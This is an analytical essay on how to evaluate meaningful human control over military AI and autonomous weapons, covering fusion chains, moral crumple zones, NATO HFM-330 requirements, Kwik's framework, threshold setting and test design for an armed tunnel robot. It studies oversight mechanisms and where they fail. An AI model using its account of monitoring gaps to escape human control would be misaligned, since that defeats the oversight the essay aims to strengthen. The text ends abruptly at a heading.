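The commander's screen shows a high-value target with a probability of 80%, but that figure assumes that the two earlier conclusions are correct. If the leader can be there only when all three are correct, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the commander overestimates the chance that the leader is there.

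Every pair could pass a well-designed test. Testers would give the link analyst vehicles that belong to the armed group, and find that the system's 80% is accurate and that the analyst spots the obvious mistakes. The same would be true at the other two desks. Nobody is careless or in a hurry, and each analyst can reject the system's conclusion.

The chain can also make weak evidence look strong by counting it twice. Suppose that one in ten pairs of vehicles on a road carries fighters, and that one type of report is nine times as likely for fighters as for civilians. After one such report, the probability that a pair carries fighters is 50%. A second, independent report would raise it to 90%. If the second report is just the first one returning through another system with a new label, the probability is still 50%, but the screen will show 90%. The circular check of the coordinates before the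 embassy bombing had a similar flaw.

In this version of the scenario, the image analyst can know how uncertain the identification is but doesn't know what will follow from it, while the commander knows what will follow but not how uncertain the identification is. Knowledge is divided in the same way between the programmers and commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example. The arrangement also fails to meet NATO's working description of control, because the person who can prevent the strike can't make an informed choice about it, even though four people have taken part and any of them could have said no.

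Boardman and McNeish warn of this risk in general terms. They write that people may control each system individually but lose control of the system of systems. This term means several separately managed systems and their users, linked so that the output of one system feeds another. They expect such links to produce behaviour nobody anticipated, and list the problem among the challenges that need further work.

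The invented case has a simple remedy. If each system passed on its uncertainty and the source of its evidence, the commander would see 51% and might ask for another look at the vehicles. But someone would first have to notice that the 80% was misleading, which testing any single desk on its own would not reveal.

### The moral crumple zone

If the strike in this scenario kills two families, investigators will find the commander's approval at the end of the record. The commander is in what Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person in this position absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

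People who have only nominal control of a system are likely to become a crumple zone. Boardman and McNeish describe the worry that armed forces will include people in a system mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame. States have discussed this worry in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The property that people's responsibility should match their ability directly guards against this. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues introduce the property by saying that people should not serve as ethical or legal scapegoats when a system goes beyond its moral limits.

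A test of the operator and machine can detect a crumple zone if the operator has too little time or a misleading display, but it is less good at finding where the blame belongs. It might show that the commander could not have known about the uncertainty, but not that an office two steps earlier had decided to leave it off the screen. This is a good reason to evaluate the organisation as well, although people can avoid blame within an organisation at least as easily as they can by blaming an operator.

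### Who answers for an organisation?

After the embassy bombing, CIA director George Tenet accepted ultimate responsibility and blamed no single organisation or individual, and he may have been right on both points. If an inspector had approved the "targeting enterprise" as a whole the month before, it would be hard to say whose assurance had been wrong.

The law offers a partial answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of liability, such as the duty to pay for damage, require only a fairly simple causal connection. An organisation can therefore owe compensation even if none of its members had control in a demanding sense. But criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. In the fusion scenario, the image analyst has some of the knowledge and the commander has the opportunity, so a prosecutor might be unable to convict either.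 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard responsibility as something only humans can have. A finding that an organisation is in control would then be incomplete without the names of the people responsible. The organisation might name a junior operator who can see the screen well but has no power to change anything, so evaluators would have to state, for each important decision, who makes it, what information they have and what they can stop. For the fusion chain, they would also have to name somebody responsible for the connections between the desks, a role that none of the four people in the example has.

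### A larger object is harder to test

The main objection to this wider evaluation is practical. Testing a lookout already takes much longer than testing a machine, and an exercise that involves analysts, commanders, lawyers and several linked systems may take weeks to prepare. After twenty such exercises without a failure, testers could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 14%. The people and systems being tested also keep changing. Five linked systems with three software versions each can form 243 combinations, and staff will come and go between exercises.

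Because real tests are so expensive, evaluators may settle for checking documents that show a policy exists, staff have attended a course and the right office signed the form. An organisation with good paperwork could pass such an evaluation with no real control, which would be nominal control on a larger scale. Evaluating more than the operator and the machine also makes it easier to shift blame. A weapons maker with a bad display could point to the army's training, and the army could point to the maker's tests.

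This is a good objection to replacing tests of machines and crews with a review of the organisation. It is much weaker if the evaluations are nested, so that each larger one builds on the results of smaller ones. Boardman and McNeish recommend something close to this. They want testers to assess human control in each system, both on its own and as part of a wider system of systems, and to assess it again when a new system is connected.

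According to Nordic Defence Sector, the final report of a NATO research task group presents a "bowtie model" that connects the individual with the system, the organisation and society, and identifies 17 possible methods of securing control, from design guidelines to organisational training. A related handbook chapter, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, starts with the small human-machine system and relates it to larger and larger ones. The model shows how the levels are related, but evaluators also need rules for combining the results from different levels.

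One such rule would require evaluators to state the assumptions behind every smaller evaluation. They might certify the link analyst and the link-analysis system only on the condition that the identification of the vehicles is certain. A larger evaluation would then check whether the organisation meets that condition, which it plainly doesn't in the fusion example. This check takes much less work than testing the analyst again. The evaluators could save their few full exercises for testing the connections. For instance, they could feed in two vehicles they know to be civilian and follow them through the chain to see whether anybody stops the strike.

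Another rule would prevent a good result at one level from cancelling a bad one at another. Good doctrine, for example, cannot make up for a lookout who confirms 85% of civilian vehicles. If the smaller evaluations keep their own results and signatures, the maker remains answerable for the display and the army for the training, whatever the general finding about the organisation.

The whole chain may not be under control even if the system passes every smaller evaluation. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop* (2024), which discusses guns that protect an area against vehicles carrying explosives, notes that problems can accumulate at several levels. A part of the machine may malfunction, a team may divide its responsibilities badly, and the system may discriminate against a group of people. Faults small enough to pass each evaluation could combine to do serious harm. A handful of exercises will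 find the common combinations but probably miss the rare ones, so an organisation would also have to look for those while the system is in use.

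## How much human control is good enough?

Evaluators need a threshold for passing or failing what they examine, whether it is a lookout, a machine or a whole chain of analysts. Cummings proposed in 2021 to certify people and machines together as "good enough" for a context of use. Good-enough control reaches a stated minimum for a given scenario without being perfect. But "good enough" can refer either to the joint system's results, such as how many civilians it kills, or to how much people influence those results, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

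### Acceptable results and sufficient influence

Suppose the machine in NATO's base-defence scenario became so accurate that it prompted its lookout only about hostile vehicles, and the lookout confirmed every prompt without looking. The results would be excellent, but the lookout would contribute nothing to them. If a sensor then failed and the machine began to prompt about ambulances, the lookout would confirm those prompts too.

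Suppose another lookout has a clear picture, several minutes for each vehicle and a machine that always obeys. This lookout knows that most drivers who ignore a shouted warning are civilians with their windows up, but thinks it worth killing fifty of them to stop one attacker. The results are appalling, even though human control is about as complete as it could be, since the lookout makes informed choices in time to decide what happens.

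The shootdown of the two Black Hawks over Iraq is a real but less pure example. The pilots identified the helicopters themselves and chose to fire. In her Technology and Society article, Cummings cites an investigation that found 130 human errors behind the accident. The pilots had plenty of influence over the result, but they were too poorly informed for that influence to count as meaningful control.

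Evaluators can roughly measure a person's influence by estimating how much their decision depends on the facts and how much the outcome depends on their decision. In the invented figures for the base, lookout A confirmed 90% of hostile vehicles and 85% of civilian ones, a difference of 5 percentage points. Lookout B confirmed 90% and 2%, a difference of 88 points. The machine engaged every vehicle that either lookout confirmed. If a faulty link lost half of B's refusals, and the machine fired whenever a refusal failed to arrive, the difference between the shares of hostile and civilian vehicles it engaged would shrink to 44 points. It would engage about 500 civilian vehicles instead of 20, even though B's judgement was as good as before.

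The number covers only decisions about individual vehicles, so it leaves out the influence of the commander who set the machine's thresholds in advance. An evaluator also can't tell from it whether 44 points is enough.

### The six dimensions

The NATO exploratory team that preceded the HFM-330 task group divided influence into six dimensions. Boardman and McNeish stress that each is a matter of degree and can change while people are using the system. The last column of the table below applies the dimensions to the lookout.

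| Dimension | What it measures | The lookout would score low if... |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How many of the possible courses of action the person can choose | the screen offers only "engage" and "ignore", with no way to order a warning shot |
| Ability to change the machine's behaviour | The functions the machine provides for this, live or by setting limits beforehand | refusals often fail to reach the machine |
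| Time | Whether the person can take in the information, decide and act before it is too late | a prompt expires after four seconds |
| Understanding of the situation | How accurate the person's picture of the surroundings is | nobody mentioned that a market opens at that hour |
| Understanding of the machine | How well the person knows its state, the origin and quality of its information, and the reasons for its advice | a heat sensor has failed and the screen doesn't show it |
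| Prediction | How well the person can foresee what the machine will do in different circumstances | the lookout can't tell which vehicles it will engage without asking |

An inspector could assess the ability to change the machine's behaviour largely by examining the machine, but the other five dimensions depend much more on who is using it and where. All six concern influence rather than results, so the lookout who would trade fifty civilians for one attacker could score highly on every row.

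Evaluators also have to decide whom to score. NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), the final report of HFM-330, distinguishes control by one person from control distributed among several, real-time from prior control, and direct from indirect control. When control is distributed, an evaluator would have to score the person who decides, and check that what the others know reaches that person. Taking the best score that anyone achieves on each dimension would be a mistake. In the intelligence-fusion example, the image analyst and the commander might between them score well on every dimension, yet the commander still can't make an informed choice.

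### Filling in the brackets

HFM-330's sample requirements follow the six dimensions, and most contain a bracketed placeholder. A system must provide "[sufficient freedom of choice]" and "[sufficient functionality]" for a trained person to affect what it does. It must supply enough information for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of the present situation and, separately, of the likely future situation in which it will act unsupervised. People must be able to predict its behaviour with "[sufficient accuracy]".

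Two requirements have no bracketed blank to fill in. People who field and operate the system must have "suitable" training environments to learn its capabilities and limitations, but "suitable" is about as open-ended as a blank. The system must also let a trained person limit its effects, for example by time, area or type of action. An inspector could quickly verify that such limits exist, but a weapon that could not be confined to an area smaller than an entire city would still meet this requirement.

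Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as, among other things, unambiguous and either testable or measurable. By that definition, the bracketed sentences aren't requirements until a project supplies the figures. Many of the acceptance tests will probably involve users in a live or simulated setting.

Filling in "[sufficient time]" alone means setting at least a time limit, the share of trained people who must be able to meet it, and an acceptable error rate. Suppose a typical lookout needs 12 seconds: four to understand the picture, two to read the machine's status, two to predict what it will do, three to decide and one to press the button. If "typical" means the median, a 12-second limit would be too short for half the lookouts. Covering 95% of them might take 25 seconds. The error rate is needed because anyone can decide in time by guessing.

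It may be impossible to give the human 25 seconds. A car at 60 km/h covers 300 metres in 18 seconds, so if the camera's range is 300 metres, the machine can't meet the requirement however well its screen is designed. The cheapest way to improve human control over the AI in this case is to leave the AI as it is and slow the cars with concrete blocks. Blocks that force drivers to slow to 20 km/h would extend the 18 seconds to 54.

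### Can strength on one dimension offset weakness on another?

Understanding can partly make up for a lack of time. A lookout who knows the machine well needs less time to interpret a prompt, and one who knows the surroundings well can more easily predict the machine's next move. But a person with no time to act cannot control the machine, however well they understand it and its surroundings.

Averaging the scores would hide a failure on one dimension. If each dimension is scored out of ten, a crew with nine on five dimensions and zero on time averages 7.5, and would rank above a crew with seven on all six. Requiring a minimum score on every dimension avoids that result. The minimums are hard to set separately, though, because 12 seconds may be plenty of time for an experienced lookout but too little for a new one to use. Evaluators would have to set the minimums for a stated kind of operator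 in a stated scenario.

Making decisions earlier partly compensates for lack of time. The commander who sets limits the day before has hours instead of seconds to decide. But the commander has to predict a situation that the lookout could have seen, and so understands it less well.

Jonathan Kwik (2022) proposes a bolder kind of compensation in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Drawing on Roorda's account of NATO targeting, he argues that commanders who understand a weapon poorly can make up for it by greatly tightening the limits on its use. How well this works depends on what enforces the limits. A small drone with fuel for ten minutes can't get far, whatever its software does. But if the poorly understood software also enforces the boundary, setting a tighter boundary on a screen adds much less protection.

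Kwik also cites an argument he and Tom van Engers made in 2021 that a weapon cannot be used lawfully if it is too opaque for its user to understand. The two positions are hard to reconcile without distinguishing between knowing how a weapon selects targets and knowing the worst it could do. A commander may have no idea which of ten tanks in an empty desert a weapon will strike first, but be certain that it can hit nothing except tanks. Not knowing how it selects targets seems tolerable there. The philosopher Seumas Miller likewise argues that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons is not necessarily a barrier to meaningful human control. In a town, where a weapon could do great harm, the commander would need to know much more about how it selects targets.

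### Better than people, or below a fixed risk

Under Cummings's 2019 standard, which concerns results, a weapon used against targets that move or appear without warning would have to prove "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances". This standard is attractive because it compares the weapon with what would happen without it. If a machine halves the number of wrongful deaths, it seems perverse to reject it for not being perfect.

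The human benchmark can change quickly, however. After the Black Hawk shootdown, commanders changed the crews' information and instructions within a day. A weapon that outperformed the pilots of 14 April 1994 might not have outperformed the same pilots a week later. A maker also has some freedom to choose the "similar circumstances" for the comparison. People perform terribly when they have four seconds and a blurred picture, so a machine could outperform them and still be terrible. And if the machine is better at identifying targets but worse at reacting to unexpected events, the standard provides no way to weigh the two.

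A comparison of error rates also ignores how often people use the weapon. If crews attack 100 targets and wrongly strike 5% of them, they make five mistakes. If a machine is wrong only 2% of the time but makes 1,000 attacks possible, the result is 20 mistakes. The machine is better than the crews by Cummings's measure, but its use leads to four times as many wrongful strikes.

"Better than humans" may be too low a standard for a joint system. In Vaccaro and her colleagues' analysis, the average human-AI pair did better than the human alone but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone.

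The alternative is a fixed maximum risk, such as engaging no more than one in a hundred civilian vehicles. This standard doesn't become more lenient when soldiers perform badly without the machine, and it can apply to a whole mission instead of a single decision. It needs a second ceiling for attackers who get through, since a machine that never fired would satisfy the first. A fixed maximum can also rule out the best option available. If soldiers without the machine wrongly engage 4% of civilian vehicles and the joint system 2%, a 1% ceiling rejects both, even though one of them has to guard the gate. Low ceilings are also expensive to test, because showing that a system stays below a lower ceiling takes more trials.

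Both standards leave out influence. Car industry engineers come closer to measuring it when they rate how easily a driver could control a hazard after a fault.

### Kwik's framework

By 2022 Article 36, the ICRC and many others had each published a list of what human control requires. The lists overlapped but didn't match. Kwik collected statements that states, organisations and scholars had made between 2013 and 2021, gave them equal weight, and looked for common elements and for causes and effects that linked them. He built on a 2020 study by Amanda Musco Eklund for Sweden's defence research agency, which had found six key elements. Kwik arrived at five and arranged them in the order in which the "deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon, would deal with them:

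- Awareness means understanding the weapon, the surroundings and how each will affect the other. It includes what the enemy may do to jam, deceive or take over the weapon.
- Weaponeering is the military term for choosing the means to achieve an effect on a target. At this step the deployer can decide not to use the weapon.
- Context control covers the limits on targets, area and time, as well as measures such as closing a road to civilians. The deployer may also stop the weapon from learning in the field, or set it to hold fire until someone fires at it. A live link to an operator who can intervene belongs here too.
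- Predictability follows from awareness and from the limits.
- Accountability follows from everything before it.

After the attack, the deployer assesses what happened and uses it to inform the next decision.

Because the later steps depend on the earlier ones, an evaluator can use the framework to trace a failure to where it began, which is more useful than having six separate scores. For example, a deployer who doesn't know how a weapon responds to smoke can't choose sensible limits for a smoky battlefield, and so can't predict what the weapon will do there.

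Kwik treats the choice not to use a weapon as the ultimate form of control. He quotes two military lawyers, van den Boogaard and Roorda, who say that full capacity to decide on a weapon's use may "fully" compensate for not understanding its possible effects. That goes too far, because the power to refuse helps little if the person holding it doesn't know when to use it. The planners of the Belgrade bombing had every opportunity to cancel it, but most of them knew of no reason to.

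The sources disagree about the live link, meaning human participation in decisions in real time. Some consider it essential, while others deny that the law requires it. Kwik includes the link but does not resolve the dispute.

Kwik offers the framework as an answer to the worry that nobody will be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. He argues that deployers who understood the weapon and could predict its behaviour had the knowledge needed for responsibility, and that they caused the result by choosing the weapon and its limits. This is persuasive when deployers really have that knowledge. In the fusion example, the commander chose the strike but did not know how doubtful the target was, so the responsibility gap remains. Kwik accepts that earlier decisions in design and procurement also matter, but he analyses only the period of use.

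In the published reviews of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, one referee called the article excellent but thought it might underestimate how much of a "black box" AI is. This concern applies directly to awareness, the step the others depend on. Kwik's method is also limited because it pools statements with equal weight, which shows what people in the debate broadly agree on but doesn't show what works.

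Kwik leaves two questions about how much control is enough to later research: how much transparency states should design into their weapons, and how much reconnaissance the law requires before an attack. His framework therefore has gaps in much the same places as the NATO requirements.

### When no success rate is enough

Some people think good results can never show that a system is under enough human control. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from Article 36's premise that force without any human control is unacceptable, a premise that makes no exception for accurate machines. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, by van Diggelen and his colleagues, requires people to make all the moral decisions. Under that requirement, a machine that had never struck a civilian would still fail if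 no person had decided that its targets should be killed.

If a program predicted guilt more accurately than juries do, and judges sentenced people on its output without anyone considering their cases, many people would object even if fewer innocent defendants went to prison. They believe that a defendant is owed a decision by someone who can answer for it.

In war, this principle may lead to more deaths. Suppose a machine alone wrongly strikes 1% of its targets, and a person working with the machine wrongly strikes 3%. Over 1,000 strikes, insisting on the person means 20 more wrongful strikes. Those who hold this view can sensibly reply that nobody should trust the 1% figure, because test conditions differ from war. But that reply is about results, and better evidence could refute it. To hold the view as a matter of principle, they have to accept the 20 additional wrongful strikes even if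 the figure is reliable.

Even on this view, evaluators need a threshold. Lookout A makes 1,000 decisions in a shift, and hardly any reflect what is in front of the camera. Roff and Moyes exclude such cases by requiring whoever presses the fire button to have "cognitive clarity or awareness", but they would have to say how much clarity is enough and whether a decision about a whole class of targets counts. The TNO researchers' own example of the Goalkeeper gun, which users allow to fire by itself only at fast incoming missiles over open water, suggests that such a decision sometimes counts.

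### Five verdicts on one lookout

Lookout B catches 90% of attackers and wrongly confirms 2% of civilian vehicles. Suppose soldiers at the same gate without the machine catch 85% and wrongly engage 4%, and the fixed maximum is 1%.

| Standard | Verdict on B and the machine | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Better than humans | Pass | They make fewer errors of both kinds than the soldiers |
| Fixed maximum risk | Fail | 2% is above the ceiling of 1% |
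| Minimum on every dimension | Unclear | B evidently had enough time and information to judge these prompts, but the scores don't show whether B could predict or stop the machine |
| Kwik's framework | Unclear | It depends mostly on the commander who chose the machine and set its limits |
| A human decision on every strike | Pass on the prompts, fail overall | Above a 70% threat estimate, the machine engages vehicles without asking |

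More trials wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because they would only narrow the uncertainty about B's 2%, and that figure is irrelevant to the last three standards. If a certificate only called B and the machine "good enough", readers couldn't tell which standard the pair had met.

An evaluator could set both a maximum level of risk and a minimum level of human influence, which would address the cases of the confirming lookout and the ruthless one. If both requirements can't be met, someone has to decide which to relax.

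### How long can a machine run unattended?

According to Kwik's sources, the longer a weapon stays active, the more likely it is to fail or to meet something unforeseen. Christopher Miller of the research company SIFT, a member of the HFM-330 group, has proposed a measure that turns this into a time limit. Robotics researchers use "neglect tolerance" to mean how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Miller's "ethical neglect tolerance" is how long a system can run unattended before the chance of acceptable behaviour falls below a threshold.

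Let P(t) be that chance, t minutes after a person last attended to the system. Calculating a time limit requires a curve for P(t) and a threshold. Assume that

P(t) = 0.999 · exp(−λt)

so the chance starts at 99.9% and declines at a rate λ, which is higher where conditions change faster. With a threshold of 0.99, the limit is reached when 0.999 · exp(−λt) = 0.99. Solving for t gives

t = ln(0.999 / 0.99) / λ ≈ 0.00905 / λ

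The system can run for about 18 minutes if λ is 0.0005 per minute, as it might be on a quiet stretch of sea, but for only about 1.8 minutes if λ is 0.005, as it might be in a busy harbour. The table shows how much the running time also depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Quiet sea (λ = 0.0005) | Busy harbour (λ = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 101 minutes | about 10 minutes |
| 99% | about 18 minutes | about 1.8 minutes |
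| 99.5% | about 8 minutes | about 0.8 minutes |

The curve is illustrative. A real system might work well for an hour and then fail abruptly when the sun gets low enough to dazzle the camera. An evaluator would have to measure the curve for each scenario, including the moments when the system fails.

The measure is useful for planning how many machines one person can supervise. Suppose each check takes two minutes. On the quiet sea, an operator could leave each machine alone for 18 minutes and so supervise ten. In the busy harbour, the operator would have to return in under two minutes and could supervise only one.

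The 99% threshold can mislead people who forget that it applies to each interval between checks. If P(t) is the chance that the system has done nothing unacceptable since the last check, then the chance of getting through 20 intervals of 18 minutes, or six hours, without an incident is 0.99^20, or 82%. An armed force that approved this threshold would be accepting nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one unacceptable act in a six-hour shift.

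Because ethical neglect tolerance measures results, it shows when a person needs to check the system again, but not whether that person could step in successfully. An operator may return on time but need three minutes to work out what is happening when the machine will fire in ten seconds. A system with no stop function could still have a long neglect tolerance if it behaves well. Good default behaviour can also lengthen it. According to Cummings, the Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield if it loses contact with its operators. This makes a lost link much less dangerous but gives the operators no more control over the aircraft. Evaluators would need to measure separately how long an operator takes to understand, decide and act, and how often that is soon enough.

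### Who sets the threshold?

Engineers can measure how quickly a system's behaviour deteriorates, but the choice between requiring 95% and 99% is a judgement about how much risk to impose and on whom. On the quiet sea, requiring 99% instead of 95% cuts the permitted time from 101 minutes to 18.

The NATO requirements leave each project to set its own thresholds, so in practice the armed force buying the system and the company building it choose them. They know the machine and the mission best, but they also want the project to succeed, and a threshold that the machine can't meet would end it.

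The maker and buyer of an AI model may also disagree about how much human control is enough. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European policy institute cep, discusses the conflict between the American company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over the safety guardrails on Anthropic's AI model, Claude. It attributes the conflict to the way militaries currently deploy such models and expects similar conflicts elsewhere. A company that builds in restrictions partly sets the threshold for its customer. It may know better than the customer where its model fails, but it has no public mandate and may know little about the mission. The defense ministry has a public mandate, but it also has the most to gain from a lower threshold.

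Governments acting alone may hesitate to require strict human control. cep argues that Western reforms based on meaningful human control make strategic sense only alongside international commitments that others can verify. Otherwise, it expects states that restrain themselves to be at a disadvantage without much humanitarian benefit. cep treats control mainly as a handicap. It is one when waiting for a person loses the engagement, but the crews who shot down their own side's helicopters would have fought better with more control. Verification would also be difficult, because foreign inspectors who examined a weapon would learn little about who operates it and how.

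How much control is enough depends on the situation, which commanders in the field know best. Boardman and McNeish list rapid reassessment during an operation among the important unsolved problems. But a commander under fire has a reason to accept less control than the designers intended. One safeguard would be to let commanders raise the required level of control on their own authority but have them ask a named superior before lowering it. The British defence ministry's policy, which Boardman and McNeish quote, similarly lets the level of control vary with the context and the system but treats the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes as essential.

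The people with the most at stake usually have no say. A strict threshold puts more of the risk on the soldiers inside the base, who may die because the machine waited for an answer, and a loose one puts more on the families driving past. Only the soldiers belong to the organisation that sets the threshold. Requiring a democratically accountable body to approve an algorithm before an agency uses it, as Green demands, would help somewhat, although the families may live in another country. It would at least force someone to publish the threshold and defend it. They should do this before testing begins, because afterwards it is tempting to settle on whatever figure the system reached.

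## How can a human-machine system be tested in a scenario?

In another of NATO's scenarios, an armed ground robot enters a tunnel. Its maker claims 99.95% accuracy, based on results from a safe environment. NATO also lists variations in which communications differ, several robots go in, or the robot is an untested prototype. HFM-330, the NATO task group on meaningful human control, kept this scenario in its final report, published in December 2025.

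An accuracy of 99.95% means one error in 2,000 judgements, but how often the robot errs depends on what the maker counted as a judgement. If the robot judges ten camera images a second and each one counts, it makes an error every 200 seconds on average. The score also depends on the mix of people in the maker's test. If only one in 2,000 carried a weapon, a program that called everybody unarmed would have scored 99.95%. The maker may also have run too few trials. If it saw one error in 2,000 independent trials, it could be 95% confident only that the true error rate was below about 0.24%, nearly five times the advertised 0.05%.

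Even a reliable figure would describe only the robot, tested without an operator in a place unlike the tunnel. To find out whether an operator can keep the robot from shooting the wrong person, evaluators have to define the intended use, recruit operators, vary the scenario, measure both the results and the operators' influence, compare these with a threshold, and state where the finding applies.

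### Fixing the use and its limits

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who had proposed that a person should choose every target by default, later suggested writing the rules for a weapon as if-then statements. As Calvert describes it, the "if" part covers the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task, and the "then" part states what a person must do. A rule for the tunnel might be that if one robot running version 4 software searches an unlit tunnel of up to 300 metres where civilians may be sheltering, then an operator must approve every shot, and the robot must hold its fire if no answer arrives within 15 seconds. Evaluators can hold each term in the rule constant, vary it or exclude it from the test.

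Testers also have to decide whose control they are testing. Calvert's framework, which is meant for any autonomous technology, places people and organisations on three levels by their distance from the machine. The nearest level contains the machine and anyone who can influence it while it operates, such as a robot's operator. People further away, such as designers and regulators, influence the machine more slowly and in more general ways.

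Calvert derived the framework from nine principles. Two are the tracking and tracing conditions of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Under the other seven, designers and evaluators should:

- distinguish control by people close to the machine from control by people far from it
- state how far the system extends, and include the interactions between its parts
- use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate them
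- change the machine or the human role in response to what an evaluation finds
- involve a broad range of the people affected
- make clear what the person does and what the machine does
- build in redundancy, so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster

The principles help evaluators avoid leaving anyone out, but they include no trials or thresholds. Calvert and his colleagues came closer to a measurement in earlier work on automated driving, with a model that scores how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. Such scores could show that one version of the tunnel robot gives its operator more control than another. An evaluator would still need trials to check that the operator uses that control well.

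It would make sense to test the robot, its operator and the officer who sets its limits before the robot enters the tunnel. If the radio link fails, only the officer's decisions will still affect what the robot does.

### Looking for moral hazards

Engineers use a hazard analysis to find physical dangers before they build or test a system. They list the possible accidents, work out what could lead to each one, and choose safeguards. A moral hazard analysis would apply the same method to moral wrongs. In economics, "moral hazard" instead means the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. That is also relevant here, since a commander may send a robot into a tunnel that would have been too dangerous for soldiers.

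The analysts would start with a list of wrongs and trace each one back to the combination of machine, people and circumstances that could produce it. They would then rate how serious and how likely each wrong is, name the people in a position to prevent it, and design a trial to test whether they can.

| Wrong | How it could happen in the tunnel | Who could prevent it | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot shoots a sheltering civilian | The camera takes a walking stick for a rifle | The operator, if the picture is clear enough | Show the same figure with a rifle and with a stick |
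| The robot shoots a fighter who is surrendering | The fighter drops the rifle just after the operator approves the shot | The operator, if the robot accepts a late refusal | Have an actor surrender two seconds after approval |
| The operator approves a shot without looking | The robot's previous forty prompts were all correct | The officer who sets the length of shifts | Plant an error late in a shift |
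| The operator takes the blame for an unavoidable shot | The link delivers the refusal too late | The maker, by recording when each command leaves and arrives | Delay a refusal, then ask an outsider to reconstruct what happened |

An ordinary safety analysis might omit the last row because nobody suffers an additional injury. The row describes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a problem that is easier to prevent before the robot goes into service than to investigate afterwards.

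The analysis depends on what the people doing it can imagine. Engineers and soldiers may think of everything an enemy could do in the tunnel but forget the families who store food there. Including people who have lived through such operations would help, in line with Calvert's principle of broad involvement. The participants will not all rank the wrongs in the same order, so the analysts should record the disagreement instead of averaging the rankings.

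### Who should operate the robot?

The maker's engineers would be poor test participants because they know the robot's weaknesses better than any soldier will. A unit that lends its people for the test will be tempted to send its best. Evaluators could avoid both problems by choosing participants at random from the people who will work with the robot, and testing them during their normal working hours.

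Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) used a similar task to study how expertise affects what operators perceive and when they intervene. In their study, 27 people with different levels of robotics expertise supervised a simulated robot as it explored four unknown tunnels by itself. They could intervene by giving the robot waypoints, or places to drive to. An armed force that plans to use both specialists and ordinary infantry would need similarly varied participants, and should report each group's results separately. Otherwise, an average of 75% could hide the fact that specialists stop 95% of the robot's errors and infantry stop 55%.

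### Varying the scenario

NATO's variations can produce many combinations. If the radio link can be good, delayed or lost, one robot or three can go in, and the robots can be the tested model or the prototype, there are 12 combinations. Adding clear or dusty air, and civilians who are present or absent, makes 48. Evaluators may not be able to run a full set of trials for each, but an overall average can hide poor results in the combination that matters most. If the operator and robot decide correctly 99% of the time with a good link and 80% with a delayed one, and the link is delayed in one mission out of twenty and good in the rest, the average is still about 98%.

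To test tracking, evaluators need pairs of trials that differ in only one relevant fact. The same actor walks towards the robot in the same way, with a rifle in one trial and a crutch in the other.

When the link is lost, the operator can't approve anything, so the trial tests what the officer decided beforehand. The robot should stop, or do whatever else the officer intended. Before the trial, evaluators could ask the officer to predict what the robot will do, then compare the prediction with what happens.

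An operator supervising several robots may run out of time. If each robot sends one prompt a minute and each answer takes 25 seconds, two robots take up 50 seconds of every minute, and three would require 75. If a second operator joins, each may assume that the other is watching the robot at the back. *Team Metrics* (2024), a paper about several people controlling several drones, calls for measures of teamwork, coordination and readiness that cover all the people and machines involved. In the tunnel, evaluators might stop a trial without warning and ask each operator which robots they are responsible for.

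A commander who doesn't know how good the untested prototype is might reasonably refuse to use it, or might send it only into a tunnel that scouts have found empty. What operators are told about a machine's testing can also affect them, as it did the West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment. In the tunnel test, evaluators could tell a random half of the operators about the 99.95% claim and see whether that half checks the robot less carefully than the others.

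Somebody should also play the enemy, with permission to jam the link, deceive the camera and learn from earlier trials. Random variation in dust and lighting is no substitute, because an enemy who finds a weakness will use it every time.

### Measuring results and influence

What evaluators should measure depends partly on why the operator is there. Boardman and McNeish list performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments among the reasons for involving people. If the operator is there for resilience, to take over when the robot breaks down, some trials have to include a breakdown.

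Evaluators can fairly easily record results such as shots at the wrong person, fighters the robot missed, and whether it finished searching the tunnel. The operator's influence is harder to measure, because a good robot makes few errors for the operator to correct. At the maker's claimed error rate, 3,000 judgements would contain only one or two errors. Evaluators therefore have to plant errors, for example by making the robot identify a civilian as a fighter, and count how many the operators stop.

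Planting too many errors would distort the measurement, because an operator who has caught five in an hour will look harder than one who has seen none all month. Evaluators can spread the planted errors thinly through long sessions, which is more realistic but takes far more of the operators' time.

Evaluators can also measure the operator's influence by removing the operator and seeing what changes. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes this kind of comparison over 16 real search and rescue missions. For the armed robot, evaluators could run each mission twice in a simulator, once with an operator and once with every prompt approved automatically. If the robot shoots the same people both times, the operator had no influence on who got shot.

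Evaluators can also freeze the simulator, blank the screen and ask the operator where the robot is, who is in front of it and what it will do next. They compare the answers with the simulator's record. This tests understanding of the situation, understanding of the machine, and prediction, which are three of NATO's six dimensions of control. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2024) argues that work on control has made too little use of research on situation awareness and human decision-making, and that it is still unclear how to turn meaningful human control into requirements engineers can verify.

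According to Nordic Defence Sector, HFM-330's final report presents 17 methods of securing control, including metrics for situational awareness. The group stresses that there is no universal solution and hopes the methods will form the basis for further research. Evaluators can choose from these methods, but would still have to assemble a test and decide what counts as passing.

### Feeling in control

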